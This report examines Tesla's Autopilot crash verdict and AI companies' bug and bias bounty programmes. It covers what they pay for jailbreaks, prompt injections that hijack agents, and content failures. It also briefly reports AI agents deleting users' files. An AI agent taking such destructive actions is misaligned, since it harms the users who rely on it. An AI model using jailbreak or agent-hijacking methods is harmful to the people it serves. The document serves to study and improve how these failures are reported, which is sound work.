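American courts have begun to decide how to divide the blame when a driver relies too much on such a system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out of the Chevrolet to look at the sky. The crash killed her and severely injured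 him.

McGee was relying on the car, not testing it, and the people he hit had not agreed to anything. But before the trial, the judge, Beth Bloom, wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life for the sake of developing their product", according to Fortune (2025). She also dismissed two of the claims, including one of defective manufacturing.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the compensation for the victims at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million as punishment. That makes $243 million for Tesla. (Some reports give $329 million, which includes the share of the compensation that the jury did not assign to Tesla.)

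The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The first two safeguards would have made the car's safety depend less on the driver's caution.

Business groups argue against the verdict in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They say that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also say that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions, and that huge awards will make companies abandon technology that saves lives. Tesla made a similar argument when it first asked the judge to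 overturn the verdict, warning that the verdict would "chill innovation" and "harm road safety", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The point about the accelerator is serious because it casts doubt on whether Autopilot could have stopped the car. It is a weaker answer to the argument for geofencing, because McGee might not have felt safe enough to look for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. Large awards may well delay some useful features, but they also make a company pay for some of the losses that bystanders would otherwise bear, which gives it a reason to fix the failures its customers find.

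Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* explains. A cap based only on Tesla's share of the compensation would cut the punitive award from $200 million to roughly $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

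## What do AI companies' bounties pay for, and what do they leave out?

AI companies' bounties mostly pay for security flaws, such as those that let an attacker read another customer's data or take over that customer's agent. They rarely pay for wrong answers, offensive replies or ordinary jailbreaks, which make up much of what users find. Some companies pay well for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but they pay only people they have approved in advance.

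### From report to payment

Someone who finds a flaw sends the company a description and the steps that reproduce it. The company, or a platform it hires such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, then triages the report by checking that the flaw is within the published scope and that nobody has already reported it. If staff can reproduce the flaw, they rate its severity, and the payment depends largely on that rating. The finder usually needs the company's agreement before publishing.

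Anthropic runs a public bounty for flaws in its software and infrastructure. Under rules dated May 2026, it acknowledges each report within three working days and pays only the first person to report a flaw. It pays one reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It may close reports written by AI if they turn out to be false or purely theoretical.

This procedure suits ordinary software. If changing one digit in a web address opens a stranger's account, it will do so every time, an engineer can fix the code, and nobody will doubt that the flaw is serious.

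Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine in one answer out of 20. A reviewer who asks the question ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the dangerous dose. The company has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model on this question might make other answers worse. The user may argue that the answer could kill somebody, but the company may not consider it a security problem because no attacker gained anything.

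Duplicates are also harder to define. Two jailbreaks may share almost no wording but both work by getting the model to play a character. A company that pays once for each underlying cause could treat nearly all such jailbreaks as a single flaw.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies wanted more evidence of impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five mentioned problems reproducing the flaw, four considered the risk low and two said they couldn't patch it. OpenAI, for example, argued that problems with a model are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

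### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues sampled 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The others may still accept reports of them. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, for instance, but the company had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code on a user's machine through prompt injection. But someone who finds a flaw can't know in advance whether the company will accept a report, and may not think it worth writing one.

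The study's percentages for particular flaws are easy to misread, because each is a share of the policies that mention that flaw and not of all the companies:

| Flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share of mentions | Share of all 264 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% | 3% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3% |
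| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 4% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% | 4% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1% |
| Hallucination (confident invention) | 7 | 1 | 14% | 0.4% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, which seems to come from dividing the one policy that accepts it by the six that exclude it, instead of by all seven.

Companies are most willing to accept a report of a flaw when they can describe the flaw as a security breach. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Neither point applies to a flaw that exposes one customer's files to another.

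Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved these companies. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%. Together these "content safety" problems made up 41%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of them. Piao and colleagues describe most public incidents as content safety problems, although 41% is the largest group rather than a majority.

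The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks, because the database relies heavily on press reports, and an offensive answer is much more likely to make the news than a security flaw that a company quietly fixes. Still, the comparison fits the cases that users have publicised, such as the advice to eat rocks.

Companies that accept AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to protect finders. Two thirds include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest.

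A finder may also have trouble working out which company to tell, because many products run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that the makers of such products either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer, so that finders can report to it directly.

### OpenAI's three kinds of bounty

OpenAI pays for security flaws, certain safety problems and jailbreaks in biology. The security bounty is the oldest. When it began, OpenAI (2023) offered $200 to $20,000, depending on severity. By March 2026 the company had rewarded 409 reports, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

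That month OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but don't count as security flaws. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information or take another harmful action, if the attack works at least half the time. Other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents can qualify if the finder shows that the harm is plausible and material. Ways of evading an account ban and replies that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information can also qualify.

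General jailbreaks don't qualify. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that only make the model rude or get it to repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm, but only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so someone who can show the harm but can't suggest a specific fix is unlikely to get paid. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the reward can reach $7,500 for a serious, consistently reproducible problem with recommended fixes.

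The 50% rule gives finders a clear target, but whether an attack meets it depends partly on how many times the company tries the attack. In a test of ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it about one time in six. With 100 tries, each error would occur in at most about 3% of tests. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tries.

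The rule also excludes some attacks that could do great damage. If a million agents read a page with planted text and the text hijacks 1% of them, the attacker controls 10,000 agents, but the attack would still be far below the threshold.

OpenAI's biology bounties pay only for very good jailbreaks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, meaning a single prompt that works on many different requests. The prompt had to get the agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a new conversation. The bounty also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

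If the results are independent, a prompt that succeeds on each question 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten in one pass.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the main prize to $50,000. Applicants must describe their experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 contest, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, so successful participants could not tell other users what had worked.

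OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses, including those for high-quality reports and loyalty, can bring the total to $172,000. In March, SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $7,500 for the safety bounty, less than a twentieth of that total.

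### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which the company asks people to report by email instead. It pays for some jailbreaks through separate, private programmes. In 2024 it invited people to attack an unreleased safety system, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). It accepted only repeatable flaws that could produce many kinds of bad output, so a single shocking answer would not have earned a payment.

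Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past the company's filters against information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* puts the maximum reward in the company's jailbreak bounty at $35,000. The bounty is open only to people with relevant experience who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

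Google opened a bounty specifically for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, which Google classes as content issues, but includes attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. A prompt injection with one of those effects would probably qualify. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly accepted prompt injections that secretly changed a victim's account, but not false or offensive answers in a user's own session.

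Google believes a bounty is the wrong format for content issues and asks people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. These reports should include the model and the context.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists rewards for flaws in its Copilot chatbot according to the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical flaw that lets an attacker insert code earns $30,000 if the report is very good and $10,000 if it is poor. With a very good report, the same type of flaw earns $5,000 at moderate severity and nothing at low severity, so a disagreement over one step in severity can decide whether the finder gets paid.

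Microsoft does not normally pay for content issues or for prompt injections that affect only the person who typed them. It also excludes cases in which Copilot appears to run code but does not. It has similar exclusions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version in its office software.

| | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Flaws in software and infrastructure; universal jailbreaks in a private programme | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters | Flaws of at least moderate severity that affect customers' security |
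| What does not | Ordinary jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and other content issues | Content issues, prompt injections that affect only the attacker |
| Where people can report excluded problems | By email | Through feedback in the product | On Microsoft's reporting site, as "AI derived harm" |
| Pay | $100 if a report leads only to a warning in the documentation; up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak | Up to $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the account | Usually $250 to $30,000 |
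| Publication | After Anthropic's written confirmation; private programme under a non-disclosure agreement | Public leaderboard credits finders | Finder coordinates the timing with Microsoft |

The two figures for Google come from SecurityWeek and from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The higher one probably includes bonuses. The leaderboard comes from Google's general bounty rules.

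Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives them written permission. Its policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, though it also refers finders to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Finders may still report similar flaws to other companies, which is useful when one technique works on several developers' products.

ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in bug bounties in a year, an average of about $36,000 each. That total covers all its products, not just AI. By October 2025, Google had paid just over $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek.

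### Bounties for evidence of bias

A bias bounty could in principle pay for reports of some of the content problems that other bounties exclude, but few organisations have tried one. For *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) searched in November 2024 and found five programmes, all time-limited contests run by American organisations. They searched only in English, so they may have missed programmes in other countries.

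The prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. The exception is a private Bugcrowd service that finds testers for its customers and pays more for more serious biases.

Some of the contests did not involve looking for bias in a product. In 2022 the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers offered $16,000 for models that could label the skin tone, apparent gender and age of computer-generated faces. Humane Intelligence, another nonprofit, held separate contests on harmful chatbot output, recognising extremist propaganda and choosing sites for planting trees in India.

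In 2024, the US Department of Defense ran the contest closest to informal probing. Participants talked to an open-source language model and looked for discriminatory answers. They had to be in the United States but did not need to know how to code. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!"

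The department also paid $250 to everyone who got through a qualifying stage. The three main prizes took $16,000 of the $24,000 pool, leaving enough for 32 of these payments. The smaller payments are useful for ordinary users, who are more likely to find one good example than to win a contest. Across the programmes, most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even where the rules did not require such a background.

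### Twitter's bias contest, 2021

Twitter held the first known bias bounty in 2021, the year after users noticed that its photo previews seemed to favour white faces. Before the bounty, the company had run its own tests, confirmed a bias, and partly withdrawn the tool that cropped the previews.

Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter Twitter's bounty. Twitter gave entrants the model that chose where to crop images and the code that used it. They had one week to find a harm that the company's own paper had not covered. Each entrant submitted a written explanation, a suggested score, and the code and images the judges needed to reproduce the result. Entrants could later publish their findings without asking for approval.

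Twitter's scoring rules gave more points for unintentional harms, which arise from ordinary photographs, than for intentional ones, which require someone to doctor an image. Within each group, denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, finances or mental state.

Four judges then adjusted the score. They gave more credit if a harm was severe, affected many users or involved more than one aspect of identity, such as race and gender together. They also gave more credit to unintentional harms that were likely and to intentional harms that took little skill to cause. Finally, they rewarded clear evidence, a good explanation of why the harm mattered, and creativity.

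First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500. There were also $1,000 prizes for the most innovative entry and the most generally applicable one. The winners included a doctoral student in computer science, the company HALT AI and a machine-learning engineer. Two of the organisers later wrote that people had reported biases well beyond race and gender, and that some entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

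About 25 entrants won nothing. The $7,000 pool averaged roughly $230 per entrant for up to a week's work, and several Twitter users complained that the prizes were too small.

The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, criticised Twitter for not recognising or rewarding the people who had first raised the problem. Most bounties pay the first person to report a flaw, but these people had reported it before the bounty existed. They could not have won with their original discovery because the rules barred entrants from repeating Twitter's own findings.

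Twitter could not easily have decided whom to pay, because so many users had contributed to the discovery. But it could at least have named the best-known of them and given them a separate award.

The League's second objection was that extra points for the number of people affected give entrants a reason to ignore harms to small groups, such as transgender people. This objection applies to most severity scales. The League also wanted Twitter to publish the winning entries' scores so that others could see how the judges had used the scale.

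Another critic, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, welcomed the contest but called the cropping tool it examined relatively unimportant. Twitter did not let contestants test the software that chose what appeared in people's timelines or which advertisements they saw. The contest carried little risk for Twitter because the tool's faults were already public and the company had partly stopped using it.

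A researcher named Lopez argued that even the access to the cropping tool was limited. Entrants could submit pictures and see how the model scored each part, but they couldn't see clearly why it gave those scores. They could still demonstrate a bias, but it would have been harder to explain its cause.

Twitter did not hold another public contest. When Kucenko and colleagues published their survey in 2025, Twitter was still the only company they knew of that had run a bias bounty for its own AI system.

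### Would an ordinary user get paid?

An ordinary user's typical discovery would probably earn nothing. ChatGPT's flattery, Bing's hostility and Google's mistakes about the year are all content problems, which these companies' public bounties now generally exclude. None of the companies would pay for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to insult someone. OpenAI could pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons, but the finder would first have to apply and be accepted.

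Agent failures have a better chance of qualifying. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, a user whose agent deleted important files could argue that it had taken a harmful action and caused material harm. But the failure would be hard to reproduce, because most of the deletions users have described happened only once, and few people would risk their files again to collect a reward.

Anthropic's rules are less favourable to such a user. They cover code and infrastructure but exclude problems with a model's responses, so a deletion caused by the model's poor judgement might not qualify. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic also holds the user responsible for the tool's changes to files in the working folder, even when other software then runs those files.

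Of the AI-specific flaws, an uninvited outsider is most likely to be paid for reporting planted text that takes over an agent. But to claim a reward from OpenAI, a victim would have to find the text, work out what it did and make the attack succeed in at least half of attempts, which is closer to a security researcher's work than to everyday use.

The procedures are also written for people who plan their tests. Anthropic requires people to create their test accounts with a special HackerOne email address and to label their requests. Microsoft asks for the conversation's ID, which a user can get by typing a command in the chat, and suggests putting a code in the test account's name. Someone who finds a flaw by accident will usually have done none of this, though they may be able to repeat the test properly afterwards.

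Users who post a flaw publicly before reporting it can also lose the reward. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for publicly disclosed flaws that it or security researchers already know about, and Anthropic wants finders not to disclose a flaw until it consents. Users who hope to be paid have reason to read the rules before posting.

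## Should developers channel users' testing through bounties, or by other means?

Developers should pay bounties for flaws that take skill to find, that a reviewer can reproduce and that attackers could copy. Most of what ordinary users find doesn't meet those criteria. Developers would probably collect more of it than bounties would if they made it easy to report inside the product and replied to each report. Where a failure could injure someone, a reward for finding it can cause harm, so companies should pay only for tests that put nobody at risk.

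### The case for bounties

A bounty pays testers for work that may take days, directs their findings to people who can fix the fault, and gives them a reason to keep the method private until the company has acted. Keeping it private matters most when a jailbreak helps with weapons or cyberattacks. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate and well-paid channel, someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market.

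A company can neglect an unpaid channel more easily than a bounty, because promising to pay for valid reports at least obliges it to read them. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article with Adam Gleave, emailed Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, to report a universal jailbreak. The email included evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. The company's bounty excludes problems with its models, so Barton-Cooper used the address that the bounty rules give for reporting them, and received only an automated reply.

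These arguments are much weaker for harmless errors, which a public post will usually bring to the company's attention soon enough.

### Report it or post it?

Suppose a tester has found a flaw and must choose between reporting it privately and posting it. Call the bounty B, the chance that the company accepts the report q, the cost of the extra effort C, and the value of posting V. That value might include attention, the satisfaction of warning others and the hope of forcing a repair. The tester does better to report privately if

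q × B − C > V

Real figures for B and q exist for curl, a free program for transferring data. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, wrote that the project had confirmed 15.4% of 477 reports as security flaws and had paid $1,220 on average. Suppose also that a careful report takes five hours, which the tester values at $150 in total, and that the tester values posting at $50.

| | In-scope finding | Out-of-scope finding | Average curl report |
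|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 2% | 15.4% |
| Expected bounty | $610 | $24 | $188 |
| Expected bounty less effort | $460 | −$126 | $38 |
| Value of posting | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Better choice | Report | Post | Post, narrowly |

With these numbers, the tester should report privately if the chance of acceptance exceeds about 16%. The company would have to offer more than $10,000 to persuade the tester to report the out-of-scope finding privately, so higher bounties are a poor way to attract reports that the rules exclude. Widening the scope or making reporting easier would be cheaper.

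Testers have to choose between posting a finding and reporting it privately only because many bounties require silence. Suppose the company lets testers publish after 90 days, and a late post is still worth $30. Reporting first then costs the tester only $20. The chance of acceptance needed to make reporting worthwhile falls to about 14%, and the average curl reporter would do better to report privately. An out-of-scope finding earns no bounty, so a user can post it and also send it to the company, if sending it takes a minute instead of five hours.

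Many people report flaws because they want them fixed, which the model doesn't account for. It also leaves out the fear of losing an account or being sued, which can stop people from doing either.

### Floods of weak reports

The same formula shows why bounties attract junk reports. If an AI tool can write a report for $1 and the report has a 1% chance of earning $1,220, the report earns $12.20 on average. Someone who sends 100 of them can expect a profit of about $1,120. If each takes an hour to check, the reviewers spend 100 hours to find one real flaw.

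This happened to curl. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, but curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

Google had similar trouble. Its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language, stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in early 2027. The pause does not affect its bounty for AI products.

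Yet Stenberg writes that worthless AI reports to curl have been "practically gone" since spring 2026, and that the project now struggles with a large number of good ones. Better AI models may explain the change, but curl had also stopped paying for reports shortly before. Google was still receiving mostly invalid reports in the autumn, when even better models were available, which suggests that money was part of the problem. Two programmes are too few to be sure, especially as Google is a much more famous target.

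A company can protect its reviewers by giving priority to people whose earlier reports were sound, but this puts newcomers, including most ordinary users, at a disadvantage. It could also require a deposit and return it unless the report is worthless. A $20 deposit would turn the junk sender's expected profit of $11.20 a report into a loss of about $8.60, but it would also deter many honest users.

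Developers can also pay for repairs. While its bounty is partly closed, Google is directing people to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. Reviewers can run a proposed repair to see whether it works. But a chatbot's users can't repair the model, so paying for repairs won't help with most of what they find.

### Do bounties attract only specialists?

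At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, 495 people tried to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). One security engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid, while the average was about $15 per participant.

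To earn a reward, participants had to show that OLMo did not behave as its published documentation claimed. At first, many submitted single prompts that had produced harmful output, which proved that a failure was possible but not that it was systematic. The judges therefore offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks after the first day because they had received so many.

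The engineer was frustrated when the judges at first rejected single prompts, and again when they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. But he learned to produce stronger evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. So small rewards can help people learn to produce better evidence, though this engineer was already a professional.

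Another participant, with a background in policy research and neural network testing, noticed that the documentation seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice. The model gave such advice readily, and some of it was false. The judges changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. This discovery required careful reading more than hacking skill, so a bounty can reward other kinds of expertise if its scope is broad enough. But the remedy was weak, because a person who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice is unlikely to have read its documentation.

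The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts, as users can in most reports. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the participants' own data. Reviewing the reports also revealed that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier.

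All this took a lot of work. Volunteers and judges talked participants through their reports in person, and most reports failed the first check. The judges also consulted specialists, including legal experts. McGregor and colleagues warn that a company whose users are more varied than the hackers who took part will need a wider range of expertise.

### Silence, and companies that grade their own faults

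AI Frontiers objects that the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons jailbreaks can silence a finder indefinitely, even after the company fixes the flaw. The agreements also leave unclear whether the finder may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

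Secrecy is reasonable for some of this material. Prompts that extract instructions for a weapon, and the model's answers to them, should perhaps never become public. That does not justify hiding that a flaw existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

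Anthropic already allows much of this for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a programme through which anyone can submit such a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing, but it shows that a company can handle dangerous findings without requiring testers to keep them secret forever.

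Companies also rate the severity of flaws in their own systems, and a low rating saves them money and embarrassment. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Testers have the opposite incentive, since a high rating improves their reputation and sometimes their pay.

The case for letting companies judge users' reports is that they understand their systems best, have the logs, and will suffer if they dismiss a dangerous jailbreak that criminals then use. That last incentive is weaker when other people would bear the harm or nobody could trace it to the company. AI Frontiers recommends published standards for severity and an appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so.

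Outside assessors can provide another check. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. These assessors can examine things that no customer sees, but ordinary users can't join them.

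### A bias bounty that a program can judge

Twitter's bias contest needed four human judges, and most bounties depend on a company's opinion of each report. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a bounty that software can judge, for one kind of bias. It applies to models whose predictions can be checked against a known answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

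Each entrant submits a rule, g, that picks out a group on which the company's model does badly, and another model, h, that does better on that group. h proves that an improvement is possible. Without this requirement, people could claim rewards for groups that are hard for any model, such as photographs of covered faces in a face-recognition system.

The company tests the submission on a holdout set, a random sample of data that entrants can't see. The software calculates the share of people who are in the group, μ, and how much the submission reduces the average error on that group, Δ. Their product, μΔ, is how much the submission would reduce the average error across the whole population.

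For example, suppose a lender's model is wrong about 10% of applicants. An entrant finds a group, making up 5% of applicants, that the model is wrong about 30% of the time. The entrant supplies a model that is wrong about that group only 10% of the time. Then μΔ = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so the overall error falls from 10% to 9%.

The company chooses a target, ε, and accepts a submission if μΔ on the holdout set is at least three quarters of ε. With ε = 0.01, the example passes easily. The company then changes its system to use the entrant's model for people in the group and the old model for everyone else. Groups can overlap, so a later change could undo an earlier one, but the full design adds a step that keeps the error on earlier groups from rising by more than a small amount.

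The secret holdout set prevents cherry-picking. An entrant might collect 50 people the model got wrong, write a rule that fits only them and call them a group. The rule would match hardly anybody in the holdout set, so μΔ would be close to zero. Entrants could still try thousands of rules until one passes by luck. To limit this, the software reports only whether it accepts each submission, and it stops after 2/ε acceptances. The holdout set must also be large enough that a rule is unlikely to pass by luck, even when entrants base new rules on earlier results.

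Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with a large enough holdout set, every accepted submission very probably reduces the overall error by at least ε/2. This limits the number of payments, because the error can't fall below zero. The lender's model starts with an error of 10%, and each accepted submission removes at least half a percentage point, so the company can accept at most 20. If it pays $1,000 for each percentage point removed, it will pay about $10,000 at most.

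The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. The proof requires a holdout set of at least 65 × ln(2U/δ)/ε³ examples, where U is the maximum number of submissions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.01, that is about 690 million examples. Allowing 10,000 submissions adds only about a fifth to this, so the method handles large numbers of submissions well. These are worst-case figures, and a refinement the paper mentions would cut them roughly tenfold, but few lenders have tens of millions of past loans to set aside.

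The software can also reject corrections that would help small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of applicants, even a perfect correction for that group can't reduce the overall error by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the software would reject it. The Algorithmic Justice League made a similar objection to Twitter's scoring. The company can accept smaller improvements by lowering ε, but halving ε requires eight times as much data.

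The paper also acknowledges that the method can find only errors that appear in the company's own data, so it will miss problems affecting people whom the company failed to sample properly. The method doesn't suit most chatbot failures, because flattery and hostility have no single right answer to compare with. Few ordinary users could build a better model than the company's. The design works best for a company that wants specialists to improve a narrow, important prediction.

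### Where a reward would pay people to create danger

Suppose a carmaker offers $500 for each video of its driver assistance running a red light, and 10,000 owners each drive an extra 1,000 miles a month to try to record one. The invented rates used earlier were one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, with drivers failing to catch one error in 100. At those rates, the extra driving would produce 10,000 dangerous errors a month, and drivers would fail to catch 100 of them.

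The reward could also make drivers slower to react. A driver who brakes as soon as the car starts to move gets a less convincing video than one who waits until it is in the junction. Any programme that pays for failures on the road would therefore have to pay as much for an early intervention as for a completed violation.

A company could limit rewards to failures that drivers come across on ordinary trips. It could check the car's records for signs that an owner was probably testing the car deliberately, such as crossing the same junction six times in an evening. It could also pay each owner a small, fixed sum at most once a year, which would remove the reason to keep looking for failures after the first payment. But some people would still go looking for the first failure, and an innocent driver who took a wrong turn might seem to be cheating.

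Bounties for driving faults are probably not worth the trouble. Owners already complain to NHTSA, without being paid, about Teslas breaking traffic laws. Companies could make these reports easier and more useful by adding a button that saves the last minute of video and driving data, and by telling owners when the fault is fixed. This wouldn't give anyone a reason to seek danger.

Companies can instead pay for tests in simulation. If an owner reports a junction where the car misreads the lights, engineers can simulate the junction and run the test thousands of times with different traffic and weather. But the simulation may leave out whatever confused the real cameras, so the company should repeat some tests on a closed track with dummies. It could invite the owner who reported the failure to take part, and pay for the day.

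Users could test agents on a copy of their data, with a fake mail server and fake payments. A company could then safely pay bounties for any destructive error an agent makes there. The copy has to be full-sized, because Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox before it misbehaved on her real one. It also has to be separate from the original, because a link between folders may have caused a Claude Code user to lose 48,000 files.

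Developers should not reward people for trying a chatbot's medical advice on themselves. Paid testers can instead play patients described in written cases, as participants did in the Oxford study.

### Routes open to ordinary users

| Route | Who can take part | Who sees the report | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Anyone, or only approved testers for the most dangerous jailbreaks | The company and any platform it hires | The company, under its own rules |
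| Report inside the product | Every user | The company | Usually nobody |
| Shared flaw report | Anyone | The organisations the reporter chooses | Nobody, unless a recipient has promised to |
| Public red-teaming event | People who attend | The organisers and the developer | The judges, during the event |
| Incident database | Anyone | The public, if the editors accept it | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, about a critical safety incident | A state office | Legal deadlines cover developers' own reports |
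| EU AI Act | Anyone, about a suspected breach | A national authority | The authority must take complaints into account |

Reporting inside the product takes the least effort, but companies often handle it badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's thumbs-down button and found that it gave no acknowledgement and no way to describe a jailbreak's method. A reference number and a reply would be easy improvements.

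Companies could also learn more by looking at these reports together. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that anyone a particular system affects should be able to report bad experiences with it. The organiser would decide in advance what pattern would lead to action, then combine the reports over time. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. If reports of an illness rise above the usual level, officials investigate, but they don't treat the reports as proof that the vaccine caused it.

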